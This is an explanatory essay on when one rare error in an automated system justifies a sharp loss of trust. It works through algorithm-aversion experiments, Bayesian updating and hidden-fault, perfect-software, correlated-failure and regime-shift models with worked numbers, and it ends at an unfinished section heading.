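# Hidden faults, regime shifts and heavy tails: when one rare error justifies a sharp loss of trust

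## Why does a large loss of trust after one error look like a mistake?

People often lose much of their trust in an automated system, such as a route planner, medical software or a chatbot, after seeing it make one striking error, even when it has worked well for a long time. Psychologists have mostly treated this reaction as a bias. If every use carries the same small chance of error, a long run of successes should count for far more than one failure, and a person who gives up on the system seems to have forgotten those successes. But a sharp loss of trust may be reasonable if the person suspects that the system has had a hidden fault all along, that it has recently changed, or that its rare errors can do enormous harm.

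Trust here means a person's estimate of the probability that the system will perform well next time. The predicted failure probability is one minus that estimate. Whether to rely on the system is a separate decision, and much of the argument that people's reactions are mistaken depends on this distinction.

### Five experiments on algorithm aversion

The view that such a loss of trust is irrational comes mainly from five experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They illustrate their idea with a commuter whose detour to avoid traffic makes them twenty minutes late. They suggest that most people would shrug off this mistake if it were their own, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made it.

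In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to forecast how real applicants would later rank among their classmates, using eight pieces of information about each one. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results, another made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

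*An example data analysis*, a later reworking of the original data, shows that 116 of the 181 people who had not seen the model perform bet on it (64%), compared with 44 of the 180 who had (24%). Seeing their own forecasts miss had almost no effect on people's choices.

The drop is sometimes smaller. Studies 3a and 3b asked people online to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid one. *Reproducing the original findings* reports that in the larger study, with 1,036 participants, 302 of 528 people (57%) chose the model without having seen it perform, and 217 of 508 (43%) chose it after seeing it perform. In Study 2 everyone saw both forecasters, and the preference for the human persisted under three different payment rules. In Study 4 the rival forecaster was another participant, and seeing the model perform still made people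 less likely to choose it.

Dietvorst and colleagues call the avoidance erroneous because it cost people money. The model beat the human forecasters in every study. Humans made 15–29% more error on the business students and 90–97% more on the airline task, and participants in every condition would have done better to bet on the model. Nor could most of them plead ignorance: of the 741 people who saw both forecasters at work, 610 saw the model do better. (Among those 610, the aversion was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.)

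In the first study, watching the model brought participants' estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth, though they were still too high. People in the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The model's average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 implies a true figure of about 18%. Those who had watched the model were wrong to rank themselves above it. They guessed 33% for their own forecasts, but the true figure was about 14%.

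These experiments also differ from the case of one rare error after a long good record. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts from an unfamiliar model, and most of the forecasts were off by some distance. Other studies have also found the opposite preference. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analytic review, tries to reconcile studies in which people prefer humans to AI with studies in which they prefer AI. Judging a reaction to a single failure requires a standard for how much that failure should change a belief.

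### Bayes' rule and a record of independent trials

The usual standard is Bayes' rule. A prior is a probability before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

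posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) introduces its subject with a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Subjects read a description of Jack, who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group learned that the description came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a second group learned that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. A reader who thinks such a description is twice as probable for an engineer as for a lawyer should multiply the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of 2. In the first group, this turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into posterior odds of 6 to 7, a 46% probability that Jack is an engineer. In the second, it turns 7 to 3 into 14 to 3, or 82%.

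The hypotheses about an automated system are its possible failure rates. An error is twice as probable at a failure rate of 2% as at 1%, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2%. A success is slightly less probable at 2% (98% against 99%), so it multiplies those odds by about 0.99, and it takes about 68 successes to undo the effect of one error. Errors are more informative than successes when both candidate rates are low, so a sensible learner should pay attention to them.

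A user will normally have more than two rates in mind. The independent-trial model assumes that every use carries the same fixed chance of error, whatever happened before, and that the user doesn't know what that chance is. Call it q. A convenient way to describe the user's uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a curve over all values of q from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to

q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1)

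The numbers a and b work like counts of errors and successes. Bayes' rule multiplies the curve's height at each candidate failure rate q by q after an error, which adds one to a, and by 1−q after a success, which adds one to b. The predicted failure probability is the curve's mean, a/(a+b).

When a = b = 1, the curve is flat (a uniform prior), so the user starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The predicted failure probability is then (errors + 1)/(uses + 2). After 99 uses without an error, it is 1/101, or 1.0%. An error on the next use raises it to 2/102, or 2.0%. After only 4 uses without an error, an error on the next use raises it from 1/6, or 16.7%, to 2/7, or 28.6%.

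| Successes before the error | Predicted failure before | Predicted failure after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 11.9 |
| 19 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 4.3 |
| 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

How far trust should fall therefore depends on the length of the record. An error in the first week of use matters much more than the same error after three years. The table also shows that the same change can sound alarming or minor depending on how it is described. After 99 successes, one error nearly doubles the predicted chance of failure but lowers the predicted chance of success only from 99.0% to 98.0%.

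The doubling comes from the uniform prior. For a user who began almost certain that the system never fails (say a = 0.01 and b = 1), the error would raise the predicted failure probability from 0.01% to 1.0%, a hundredfold increase. But the absolute rise is small under any Beta prior. If N is a + b plus the number of uses so far, one error raises the predicted failure probability by (N−a)/(N(N+1)), which is always less than 1/(N+1). After 99 successes, the rise is therefore less than one percentage point.

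Under this model, a collapse of trust therefore looks like a mistake. A user whose trust falls from 99% to 75% after one error in a hundred uses has lowered it about 25 times as much as the model permits. Justifying a larger drop requires a different kind of prior, such as a mixture model, in which the user is unsure which of several processes produces the results.

### A small change of belief can flip a decision

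So far this concerns what the user believes, but an onlooker sees whether the user keeps relying on the system. That reliance can change completely even when the user's belief has hardly changed.

Suppose that checking one of the system's answers takes a minute and catches every error, and that an error which slips through wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average once the predicted failure probability exceeds 1/60, or about 1.7%. After 99 successes the probability is 1.0%, so the user has no reason to check. One error raises it to 2.0%, so the user should now check every answer. To an observer, this looks like a complete loss of trust after a single failure, but trust fell by only one percentage point, as the Beta model requires. Nineteen further successes would bring the probability back below the threshold.

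In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a moderate loss of confidence in the model was enough to lead many participants to choose the human instead. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model perform. The researchers found that people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, while those who had seen it were about equally confident in both. Most people with equal confidence in the two chose the human. The loss of confidence doesn't explain everything, because seeing the model perform reduced the number who chose it even after accounting for their stated confidence.

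A threshold can make a large change of behaviour reasonable, but only if the threshold itself is reasonable. In the checking example, it comes from the costs of the two options. In a choice between two forecasters with equal pay for equal accuracy, it should be the other forecaster's accuracy. Dietvorst argues in Chicago Booth's *Why we prefer human judgment algorithms* that people ask whether the algorithm will meet some performance target, when they should ask whether it will do better than human judgment. Someone who drops a forecaster for missing a target and switches to a less accurate one has made a poor decision, even if every belief behind it was correct.

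We therefore cannot tell from a change in behaviour alone how much trust people have lost. We have to ask them for their estimates, or at least know what alternative they had and how much an error would harm them.

### When a large drop is base-rate neglect

The usual name for forgetting the record is base-rate neglect: giving too little weight to background frequencies when a striking new case appears. Benjamin and colleagues give it an exact form. A person who commits it uses the likelihood ratio correctly but raises the prior to a power α below one:

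posterior odds = likelihood ratio × (prior odds)^α

When α is 1 this is Bayes' rule, and when α is 0 the person ignores the prior. In the example of the engineers and lawyers, raising the number of engineers in the pool from 30 to 70 should have multiplied the odds that Jack was an engineer by about 5.4, however informative the subjects found his description. Averaged over this description and four like it, the subjects' answers were 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70, so the odds were multiplied by only 1.2. An α of roughly 0.12 would produce that result.

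The definition covers track records as well as population statistics. Benjamin and colleagues apply it to any prior belief, including one that a person has built up from earlier observations. In the Beta model with a uniform prior the effect is easy to work out. After 99 successes the curve is proportional to (1−q)^99, and raising it to the power α gives (1−q)^(99α). The person reacts to the error as if the system had only 99α successes to its name. With α at one half, the predicted failure probability after the error is 3.8% instead of 2.0%. With α at 0.12 it is about 13%, and with α at 0 it is two thirds, since the error is then the only thing the person knows about the system. (These figures assume that the person thinks in terms of evenly spaced failure rates. In this model of neglect, unlike Bayes' rule, the answer changes with the way a person divides up the possibilities.)

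That calculation discounts the record once, at the moment of the error. Benjamin and colleagues assume instead that people discount their prior every time they learn something, so old successes fade as new ones arrive and confidence stays limited. With α at 0.9, the remembered record is never worth more than ten successes, and the predicted failure probability never falls below 8.3%, however long the good record lasts. An error raises it to 16.7%. Someone who was 99% confident yesterday and is 75% confident today doesn't fit this pattern and must have discounted the record suddenly.

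Suppose a user has seen 99 successes and one error and now puts the chance of an error on the next use at 25%. With a uniform prior, that would be the right estimate after five successes and one error. If the user agrees that every use carries the same fixed chance of failure, they have in effect ignored 94 successes, and it is fair to call this base-rate neglect.

Even then, a different mistake could explain the loss of trust. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* notes that people may give too little weight to the prior, the likelihood or both, and the likelihood can also get too much weight. Someone who remembers all 99 successes but counts the one error as ten would estimate the error rate at 11/111, or 9.9%. A base-rate neglecter with an α of about 0.17 would give the same estimate, so a single estimate taken after the error cannot show which mistake a person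 made.

The benchmark is also open to question if the user doesn't agree that every use carries the same chance of failure. Base-rate neglect means mishandling a prior, so a user doesn't commit it just by having a different prior from the onlooker's.

### A trust model that counts failures more heavily

To predict how people will respond to a robot, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a formal model that can count an error more than once. It describes a person's trust at each moment with a Beta distribution and uses the average as the predicted level. The ordinary model adds one for every outcome, but theirs adds a weight w_s for a success and a different weight w_f for a failure. Each person has their own weights and starting point.

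Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones and looked out for threats, with help from detectors that sometimes missed threats or raised false alarms. The detectors were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after every trial. For most people, the best-fitting weight on failures (w_f) was larger than the weight on successes (w_s). With trust on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang did not compare it with a Beta model that weights failures and successes equally, so we can't tell from this result how much the extra weight on failures improved the fit.

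Part of the asymmetry between failures and successes arises even when both get equal weight. In the ordinary Beta model, after 99 successes, another success lowers the predicted probability of failure by about 0.01 percentage points, while an error raises it by about 0.97, a hundred times as much. In general, a failure lowers trust in an already trusted system more than a success raises it. Only the extra weight on failures, the excess of w_f over w_s, departs from Bayes' rule for independent trials.

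If that weight is free to vary, the model can reproduce almost any drop in trust. After 99 successes, a user who counts one error ten times raises their estimated error rate from 1.0% to 9.9%, and one who counts it 99 times raises it to 50%. This flexibility explains why the model fits people's behavior well, but a good fit doesn't justify the behavior. Under the independent-trial model, an error is one observation, so counting it ten times adds nine observations that never happened.

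The cost of doing so shows up in the long run. With equal weights, trust settles at the system's true reliability r. With unequal weights it settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1−r) × w_f)

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Even after thousands of trials, a person with those weights would end up with 78% trust in a drone that is 90% reliable, and 48% trust in one that is 70% reliable. Failures often matter more than successes, which is a reason to set a stricter threshold for relying on the drone, but not to lower the estimate of its reliability.

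The word "Bayesian" in this work can mislead. Guo and Yang themselves apply Bayes' rule to estimate each participant's weights from that person's reports. They also use "Bayesian decision maker" for the largest of their three types of participant, those whose trust rose and fell with the drones' performance and then levelled off. A person's trust can follow that pattern even when w_f is far above w_s.

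Their model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation. Participants need not have assumed this, and one who wondered whether the detectors had started to go wrong could have had a reason to give failures extra weight. That participant's fitted weights would look the same as those of someone who had overreacted.

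## How does suspecting a hidden fault change the calculation?

A hidden fault is a defect present from the start that has not yet shown itself. A user who suspects one believes that the system is probably fine but could be faulty. An error is then both a failure and evidence about whether the system has the fault.

The simplest mixture model of this suspicion has two types of system. A sound system makes errors at a low rate q_G and a faulty one at a higher rate q_B. Before using the system, the user assigns probability π to it being faulty. Each type still follows the independent-trial model, but the user doesn't know which type they have.

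### A sound system or a faulty one

By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds of a fault by (1−q_B)/(1−q_G), and an error multiplies them by q_B/q_G. After n successes and one error:

odds of a fault = π/(1−π) × ((1−q_B)/(1−q_G))^n × q_B/q_G

If p is the resulting probability of a fault, the predicted failure probability is p × q_B + (1−p) × q_G.

Suppose that the prior probability of a fault, π, is 5%, that a sound system errs once in a thousand uses (q_G = 0.1%) and that a faulty one errs once in five (q_B = 20%). Each success then multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.8 and each error multiplies them by 200, so it takes about 24 successes to undo one error. Ten successes in a row lower the probability of a fault from 5% to 0.6% and predicted failure to 0.2%. An error on the next use raises the probability of a fault to 53% and predicted failure to 10.7%. Predicted failure therefore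 rises by 10.5 percentage points, whereas under any Beta prior an error after ten uses would raise it by at most about 9 points.

| Successes before the error | Probability of a fault after the error | Predicted failure before | Predicted failure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1.1% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.2% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
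| 99 | 3 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 99 successes, the error changes almost nothing. A system that fails one time in five has about one chance in four billion of completing 99 uses without an error, so a fault of this kind would already have caused one. The user should conclude that the system is sound and has made one of its rare ordinary errors.

This is a serious limit on the argument from hidden faults. If a fault makes a system fail often, at a fixed rate and independently from one use to the next, suspecting it cannot justify sharp distrust after a long clean record. A milder fault could survive the record more easily, but there would be less to fear from it. With π at 5% and q_G at 0.1%, no value of q_B takes predicted failure above about 0.4% after 99 successes and one error. (The worst value is about 2%.)

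### Software that may be perfect

The drop in trust after a long record can be much larger if the user believed that the system might never fail. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this belief for decades. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) contrasts two ways of gaining confidence in a program. A "statistical" assessor runs it under realistic conditions and estimates its failure rate, while a "perfectionist" looks for evidence that it has no defects, such as inspections and formal proofs. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who build or approve life-critical software think like perfectionists. They see an extra check as raising the chance that the program has no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering its failure rate.

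Similarly, the computer scientist John Rushby thinks the work required by the official guidelines for certifying aircraft software produces evidence that the software may be perfect, rather than evidence that it is extremely reliable, according to *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015). "Perfect" here means only that the software will never fail in a particular operating environment.

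Perfection matters most over a long working life, because even with a very low failure rate, the chance of at least one failure grows with each demand. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that software will handle 100 demands without failing requires a failure rate of about one in 10,000 demands, and the same confidence for 10,000 demands requires about one in a million. Someone who is 99% sure that the software is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will handle any number of demands without failing.

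Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, express this belief as a prior that puts some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive rates. Each success then makes a zero failure rate more likely, and a single failure rules it out.

Suppose a user gives a program a 50% chance of being perfect and, if it isn't, treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A perfect program will certainly produce 99 successes in a row, while an imperfect one, averaged over all those rates, has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. After 99 successes, the probability that the program is imperfect is 1/101. If it is imperfect, the probability that its next run fails is also 1/101, as in the Beta model. The overall probability that the next run fails is the product of the two, about 0.01%.

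An error on the next use proves that the program is imperfect. That leaves the user with the ordinary Beta model, which gives a 2.0% chance of failure after this record. The predicted chance of failure has risen 200-fold, but the predicted chance of success has fallen only from 99.99% to 98.0%. This fall is larger than for someone who used the Beta model from the start, but only because the first user trusted the program more before the error. After the error, both users should trust it equally.

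The result doesn't depend on the program being perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that even a long, spotless record can't make anyone certain that an older program was free of faults, since its failure rate might just have been very close to zero. If the best case in this example is one failure in a million uses instead of none, the predicted failure rate after the error is 1.9%. If it is one in 10,000, the error is as likely to have come from a nearly perfect program as from an imperfect one, and the predicted failure rate is 1.0%.

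Few programs justify such a prior. Bertolino and Strigini note that most practitioners would give well-known products such as popular word processors a negligible chance of having no defects. They find a claim of perfection plausible for a very simple and very carefully checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They also find it plausible that a program is free of a particular kind of failure if a formal proof has ruled that kind out. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is far more complex than the simple program. A user might still hold a narrower belief, such as that a banking assistant never sends money without asking, and one counterexample would refute it.

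Being confident that software is perfect also leaves open how badly it would behave if it did have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples of systems developed to be extremely reliable. The Space Shuttle's software initially had a bug with a more than 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail. A single realistic test would have revealed the Ariane defect, so Bertolino and Strigini recommend such testing even for software that is probably perfect.

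### The worst faults are not the most frequent ones

To use such a prior, an assessor has to decide how likely each positive failure rate is, usually with little evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this by finding the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction after a run of successes. They prove that this prior puts all the probability of imperfection on a single failure rate.

That rate is neither very high nor very low, because if an imperfect program always failed, one success would prove the program perfect, and if it almost never failed, its imperfection would hardly matter. With a 50% chance of perfection and 99 successes, the worst rate is about 1.3%, which gives a predicted failure probability of about 0.3% for the next use. An error would then raise that probability to 1.3%. The authors warn that a prior that looks pessimistic at the start can therefore lead to optimistic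 conclusions later. For example, the faulty system that failed one time in five looked alarming at first, but a few dozen successes made it irrelevant.

Even under the worst prior, a clean record justifies some confidence that a system will keep working. In one example, engineers give a safety system in a fleet of cars a 50% chance of having no faults, and the fleet then runs for a year without a failure. The chance of another year without a failure is above 80%.

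Zhao and colleagues use a similar method to find the lowest probability of perfection that an assessor could justify. They ask the assessor for only two beliefs: the probability of perfection, and the probability that an imperfect program's failure rate lies below some chosen value. The result was too pessimistic to be of much practical use, so they invite the assessor to remove any priors that seem unbelievable, but only before seeing the test results. Otherwise an assessor could change the prior to get a preferred answer.

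A backup system can also be much more valuable if it might be perfect, and a single error can then remove much of that added value. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Bev Littlewood and Rushby about a safety system with two channels, where either channel alone can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and has a known failure rate. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect. The chance that both fail on the same demand is at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If these are one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the limit is one in 100,000. A single failure of B would prove it imperfect and raise the limit a hundredfold, to one in a thousand.

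### Faults that show themselves in bursts

All of these calculations assume that a faulty system's failures are independent. But a program often fails on a whole region of related inputs, so a series of similar inputs can make it fail several times in a row. Independence is more reasonable when demands are rare and the system effectively resets between them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to allow for doubts about independence.

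They use a model with two numbers: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the uses are independent, and if λ is larger than x, failures come in clusters. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1−x) × (1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x))^(n−1)

When λ is 1, this equals 1−x however large n is. The system either always works or always fails, so the user learns no more from a thousand successes than from one.

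Salako and Zhao ask an assessor how likely successive results are to be positively correlated, and how likely they are to be negatively correlated. They then work out the lowest confidence the assessor could have in the system after a run of successes. In this worst case, the systems with unacceptably high failure rates are the ones that fail in clusters, which helps them get through testing unnoticed. Salako and Zhao applied the method to the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

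Their method covers only tests without a failure, but the same model can show what an error would do. Suppose a faulty system still fails 20% of the time overall, but λ is 0.9. Its failures then come in runs of ten on average, with about 40 successes between runs. Its chance of getting through 99 uses without an error is now 6.7%, instead of one in four billion.

If π is still 5% and a sound system still errs independently once in a thousand uses, an error on the hundredth use raises the probability of a fault from 0.4% to 8.9%. Because a faulty system that has just failed is very likely to fail again, the predicted probability of failure rises from 0.1% to 8.1%. A fault that causes frequent errors can therefore justify a large loss of trust after a long good record if those errors come in bursts. A fault that begins later could also justify one, but showing this requires a model in which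 the system changes.

### How improbable data revive a neglected hypothesis

A user may not have considered a hidden fault before the error. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes explains how surprising data can bring such a possibility back into consideration. He imagines eleven machines making widgets. In ten of them, one widget in six is defective, and in the eleventh, one in three is. An inspector opens an unlabelled box from one of the machines and finds that the first 50 widgets are all defective. If only those two rates are possible, the inspector should be almost certain that the box came from the eleventh machine.

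This conclusion defies common sense, because a machine that makes one defective widget in three is very unlikely to produce 50 in a row. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, that the machine is badly broken and 99% of its widgets are defective. He gives this a prior probability of one in a million, so it normally makes no difference. But after eleven defective widgets in a row, it becomes more likely than the other two hypotheses combined. Jaynes calls it a "dead hypothesis" that unexpected data have revived.

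A few good widgets can keep the broken-machine hypothesis unlikely, because one good widget lowers its odds by more than two defective ones raise them. In the long run, the hypothesis becomes likely only if more than about 79% of the widgets are defective. Similarly, 99 successes are such strong evidence against a fault with a 20% failure rate that one more error cannot make that fault likely, as long as a sound system could also have made the error.

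If a sound system could never fail, one error would prove that the system was faulty, and the predicted failure rate would jump to 20% even after 99 successes. This sharp loss of trust depends on assuming that no failure rate between 0 and 20% is possible. Suppose the user instead allows a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. After 99 successes and one error, this possibility is about 40 times as likely as the 20% fault, because it includes low failure rates that fit the record much better. The predicted failure rate then rises to only 2.4%.

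In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes discusses a published report that Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly in telepathy experiments, when chance alone would have given about 7,420. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. But recording mistakes, tricks and selective reporting could also explain the score. Jaynes considers each more plausible than telepathy, so the result makes him suspect deception or error.

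An apparent failure by an automated system may be the user's mistake, such as typing the wrong thing or misreading a correct answer. In the example with ten successes before the error, suppose the user makes such a mistake once in every 200 uses. After an apparent error, the probability that the system is faulty is then 16% instead of 53%, and the predicted probability of failure is 3.3% instead of 10.7%. Checking whether the system really made the error could therefore greatly change how much trust the user should lose.

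Users don't have to imagine every possible fault in advance, but they should leave some probability for the unexpected. No amount of evidence could change a prior of zero, which Jaynes calls "too dogmatic" in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the textbook chapter that deals with telepathy.

### When a claimed error rate may be wrong

Often the user's main reason for trusting a system is someone else's claim about how rarely it fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine this problem for calculations that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

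P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument was most likely flawed.

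The same formula applies to a claimed error rate. Suppose a company says that its software makes one error in a million uses. A customer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the company's analysis is wrong and the true rate is 1%. The probability of an error on the first use is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the first use does produce an error, the probability that the company's figure is wrong rises from 0.1% to about 91%. As with Jaynes's broken machine, the possibility of a flawed analysis hardly mattered until something happened that the accepted explanation made almost impossible.

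A long error-free record may not remove this suspicion, because software with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting through 99 uses without an error. If the error comes on the hundredth use, there is a 79% chance that the company's figure is wrong. The predicted chance of failure rises more than a thousandfold, from about five in a million to 0.8%. The customer then has good reason to stop believing the company's figure, but should still expect errors to be rare.

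Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a bug that went unnoticed for nine years in a widely used search routine in Java's standard libraries. The bug appeared only in searches of very large lists, so successful searches of shorter lists would not have revealed it.

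Ord and colleagues argue that when a claimed probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so a flawed analysis is more likely to have understated the error rate than overstated it. The forum essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that doubt about an argument should move people back towards what they would have believed without it. If a company's analysis is the only reason to think that its software is unusually reliable, a customer who doubts the analysis should expect an error rate closer to that of similar software. The essay gives a lottery with a billion players as an exception. Someone may have rigged it, but there is no more reason to think that they favoured one player than another.

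Doubt about the analysis matters much less when the claimed error rate is higher. Suppose the company claims a rate of 1%, and the customer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the true rate is 20%. An error on the first use then raises predicted failure only from 1.0% to 1.4%, because such an error was already unsurprising at the claimed rate. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that both are flawed, so an independent test of the software could also reduce doubt about the company's claim.

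### The fault's share of expected errors

The same rule explains when an error should change the user's mind in all of these examples. In the two-type model, the predicted failure probability before the error has two parts: p × q_B from the possibility of a fault, and (1−p) × q_G from the ordinary errors of a sound system. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a fault after an error equal to the fault's share of the total:

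probability of a fault after an error = p × q_B / (p × q_B + (1−p) × q_G)

After ten successes in the original example, the probability that the system has a fault and makes an error is 0.114%, and the probability that it has no fault and makes an error is 0.099%, so the probability of a fault after an error is 53%. An error warrants a sharp update when the suspected fault would account for a large share of the errors the user expects. How far trust should then fall depends on how often a faulty system is likely to fail afterwards. For the program that might have been perfect, imperfection accounts for every expected error, but an imperfect program that has succeeded 99 times would probably fail only rarely.

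The rule also means that a single error can matter more for a system with a better reputation, because an error is stronger evidence of a fault when a sound system would rarely make it. Suppose a sound system errs on 5% of uses instead of 0.1%, with everything else in the original example unchanged. After ten successes, an error raises the predicted chance of failure only from 5.1% to 5.5%. In the original example, the same error raises it from 0.2% to 10.7%.

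## What if the system has changed since it earned its good record?

A hidden fault is present from the start, so a long run of successes can all but rule out one that causes frequent errors. Those successes cannot rule out a later regime shift, a change in the system's error rate that the user cannot see directly. A supplier might replace the software behind a service overnight, or a camera system that worked all summer might start to fail in winter light. Past successes show that the system was sound when it produced them, but they are weaker evidence that it is still sound.

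### Updating on the outcome, then allowing for a change

As before, a sound system errs at a low rate q_G and a faulty one at a higher rate q_B. Suppose the system starts out sound, and after each use it switches permanently to the faulty regime with a small probability s, called the switching probability. Let p be the probability, just before a use, that the system is in the faulty regime. The user revises p in two steps.

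The first step applies Bayes' rule to the outcome, just as for a hidden fault, and turns p into a new probability p′. The second step allows for the chance that a system which was still sound has since changed:

new p = p′ + s × (1−p′)

Predicted failure for the next use then follows from the new p in the same way as before.

Suppose a sound system errs once in a thousand uses (q_G = 0.1%), a faulty one errs on 30% of uses, and a sound system has a 0.3% chance of becoming faulty between uses. During a long clean run, p, the probability that the system is faulty, settles at about 1.0%. Each further success lowers it to 0.7%, and the possibility of a switch before the next use raises it back to 1.0%. The predicted chance of failure on the next use is therefore 0.4%. An error is 300 times as probable if the system is faulty as if it is sound, so one error raises p from 1.0% to about 75% and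 the predicted chance of failure from 0.4% to about 22.6%.

If the same fault could only have been there from the start, predicted failure would stay at 0.1% after 99 successes and an error.

The length of the clean run hardly matters in this model. For a user who starts out certain that the system is sound, an error after ten successes raises the predicted chance of failure to 22.4%, almost the same as after ten thousand. Old successes count for little because the system could have changed after any of them. Even if the user knew that the system was sound on its last use, there would still be a 0.3% chance that it was faulty on the next.

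### How often changes happen compared with ordinary errors

The result depends mainly on the ratio of two rates. During a clean run, the odds that the system has changed without yet showing it settle at roughly s/q_B, because a faulty system takes about 1/q_B uses to make its first error. An error multiplies those odds by q_B/q_G. The q_B cancels, which leaves

odds of a change after an error ≈ s / q_G

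In the example this is 0.3% divided by 0.1%, or 3 to 1. Changes happen three times as often as ordinary errors, and each change soon produces an error, so about three in four of the errors that end a clean run come from a change. The severity of the fault hardly affects these odds, provided the faulty system is much worse than the sound one, but it does affect how far trust should fall.

| Switching probability per use | Predicted failure before the error | Chance of the faulty regime after the error | Predicted failure after the error |
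|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 91% | 27.4% |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 75% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% | 15.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | 2.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |

A user who thinks the system changes once in 100,000 uses therefore has little reason to react to one error. The argument for sharp distrust holds only if changes are at least about as common as a sound system's ordinary errors.

A long clean record is evidence that changes are rarer than the user thought, but also that a sound system's ordinary errors are rarer. A system with the rates in the main example has only about a 2% chance of completing 1,000 uses without an error, so a user who has seen that happen should suspect that the switching probability is below 0.3%. Suppose the user starts out treating every value of the switching probability, s, and of the sound system's error rate, q_G, as equally plausible, and knows only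 that a faulty system errs 30% of the time. A clean record then lowers both estimates together, and their ratio stays near one. An error after 99 successes raises the predicted chance of failure from about 2% to about 17%, and an error after 9,999 successes raises it from about 0.02% to about 15%. Learning from the record therefore doesn't remove the sharp loss of trust, unless the user has other evidence that changes are much rarer than ordinary errors.

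Users sometimes know when a change could have happened. Suppose the system can change only when its supplier updates it, and each update has a 5% chance of making it faulty. An error on the first use after an update raises the predicted chance of failure to 28%. An error after 30 clean uses would leave it close to 0.1%, because a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already. This is the hidden-fault model with the record starting at the last update.

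### When the new error rate is unknown

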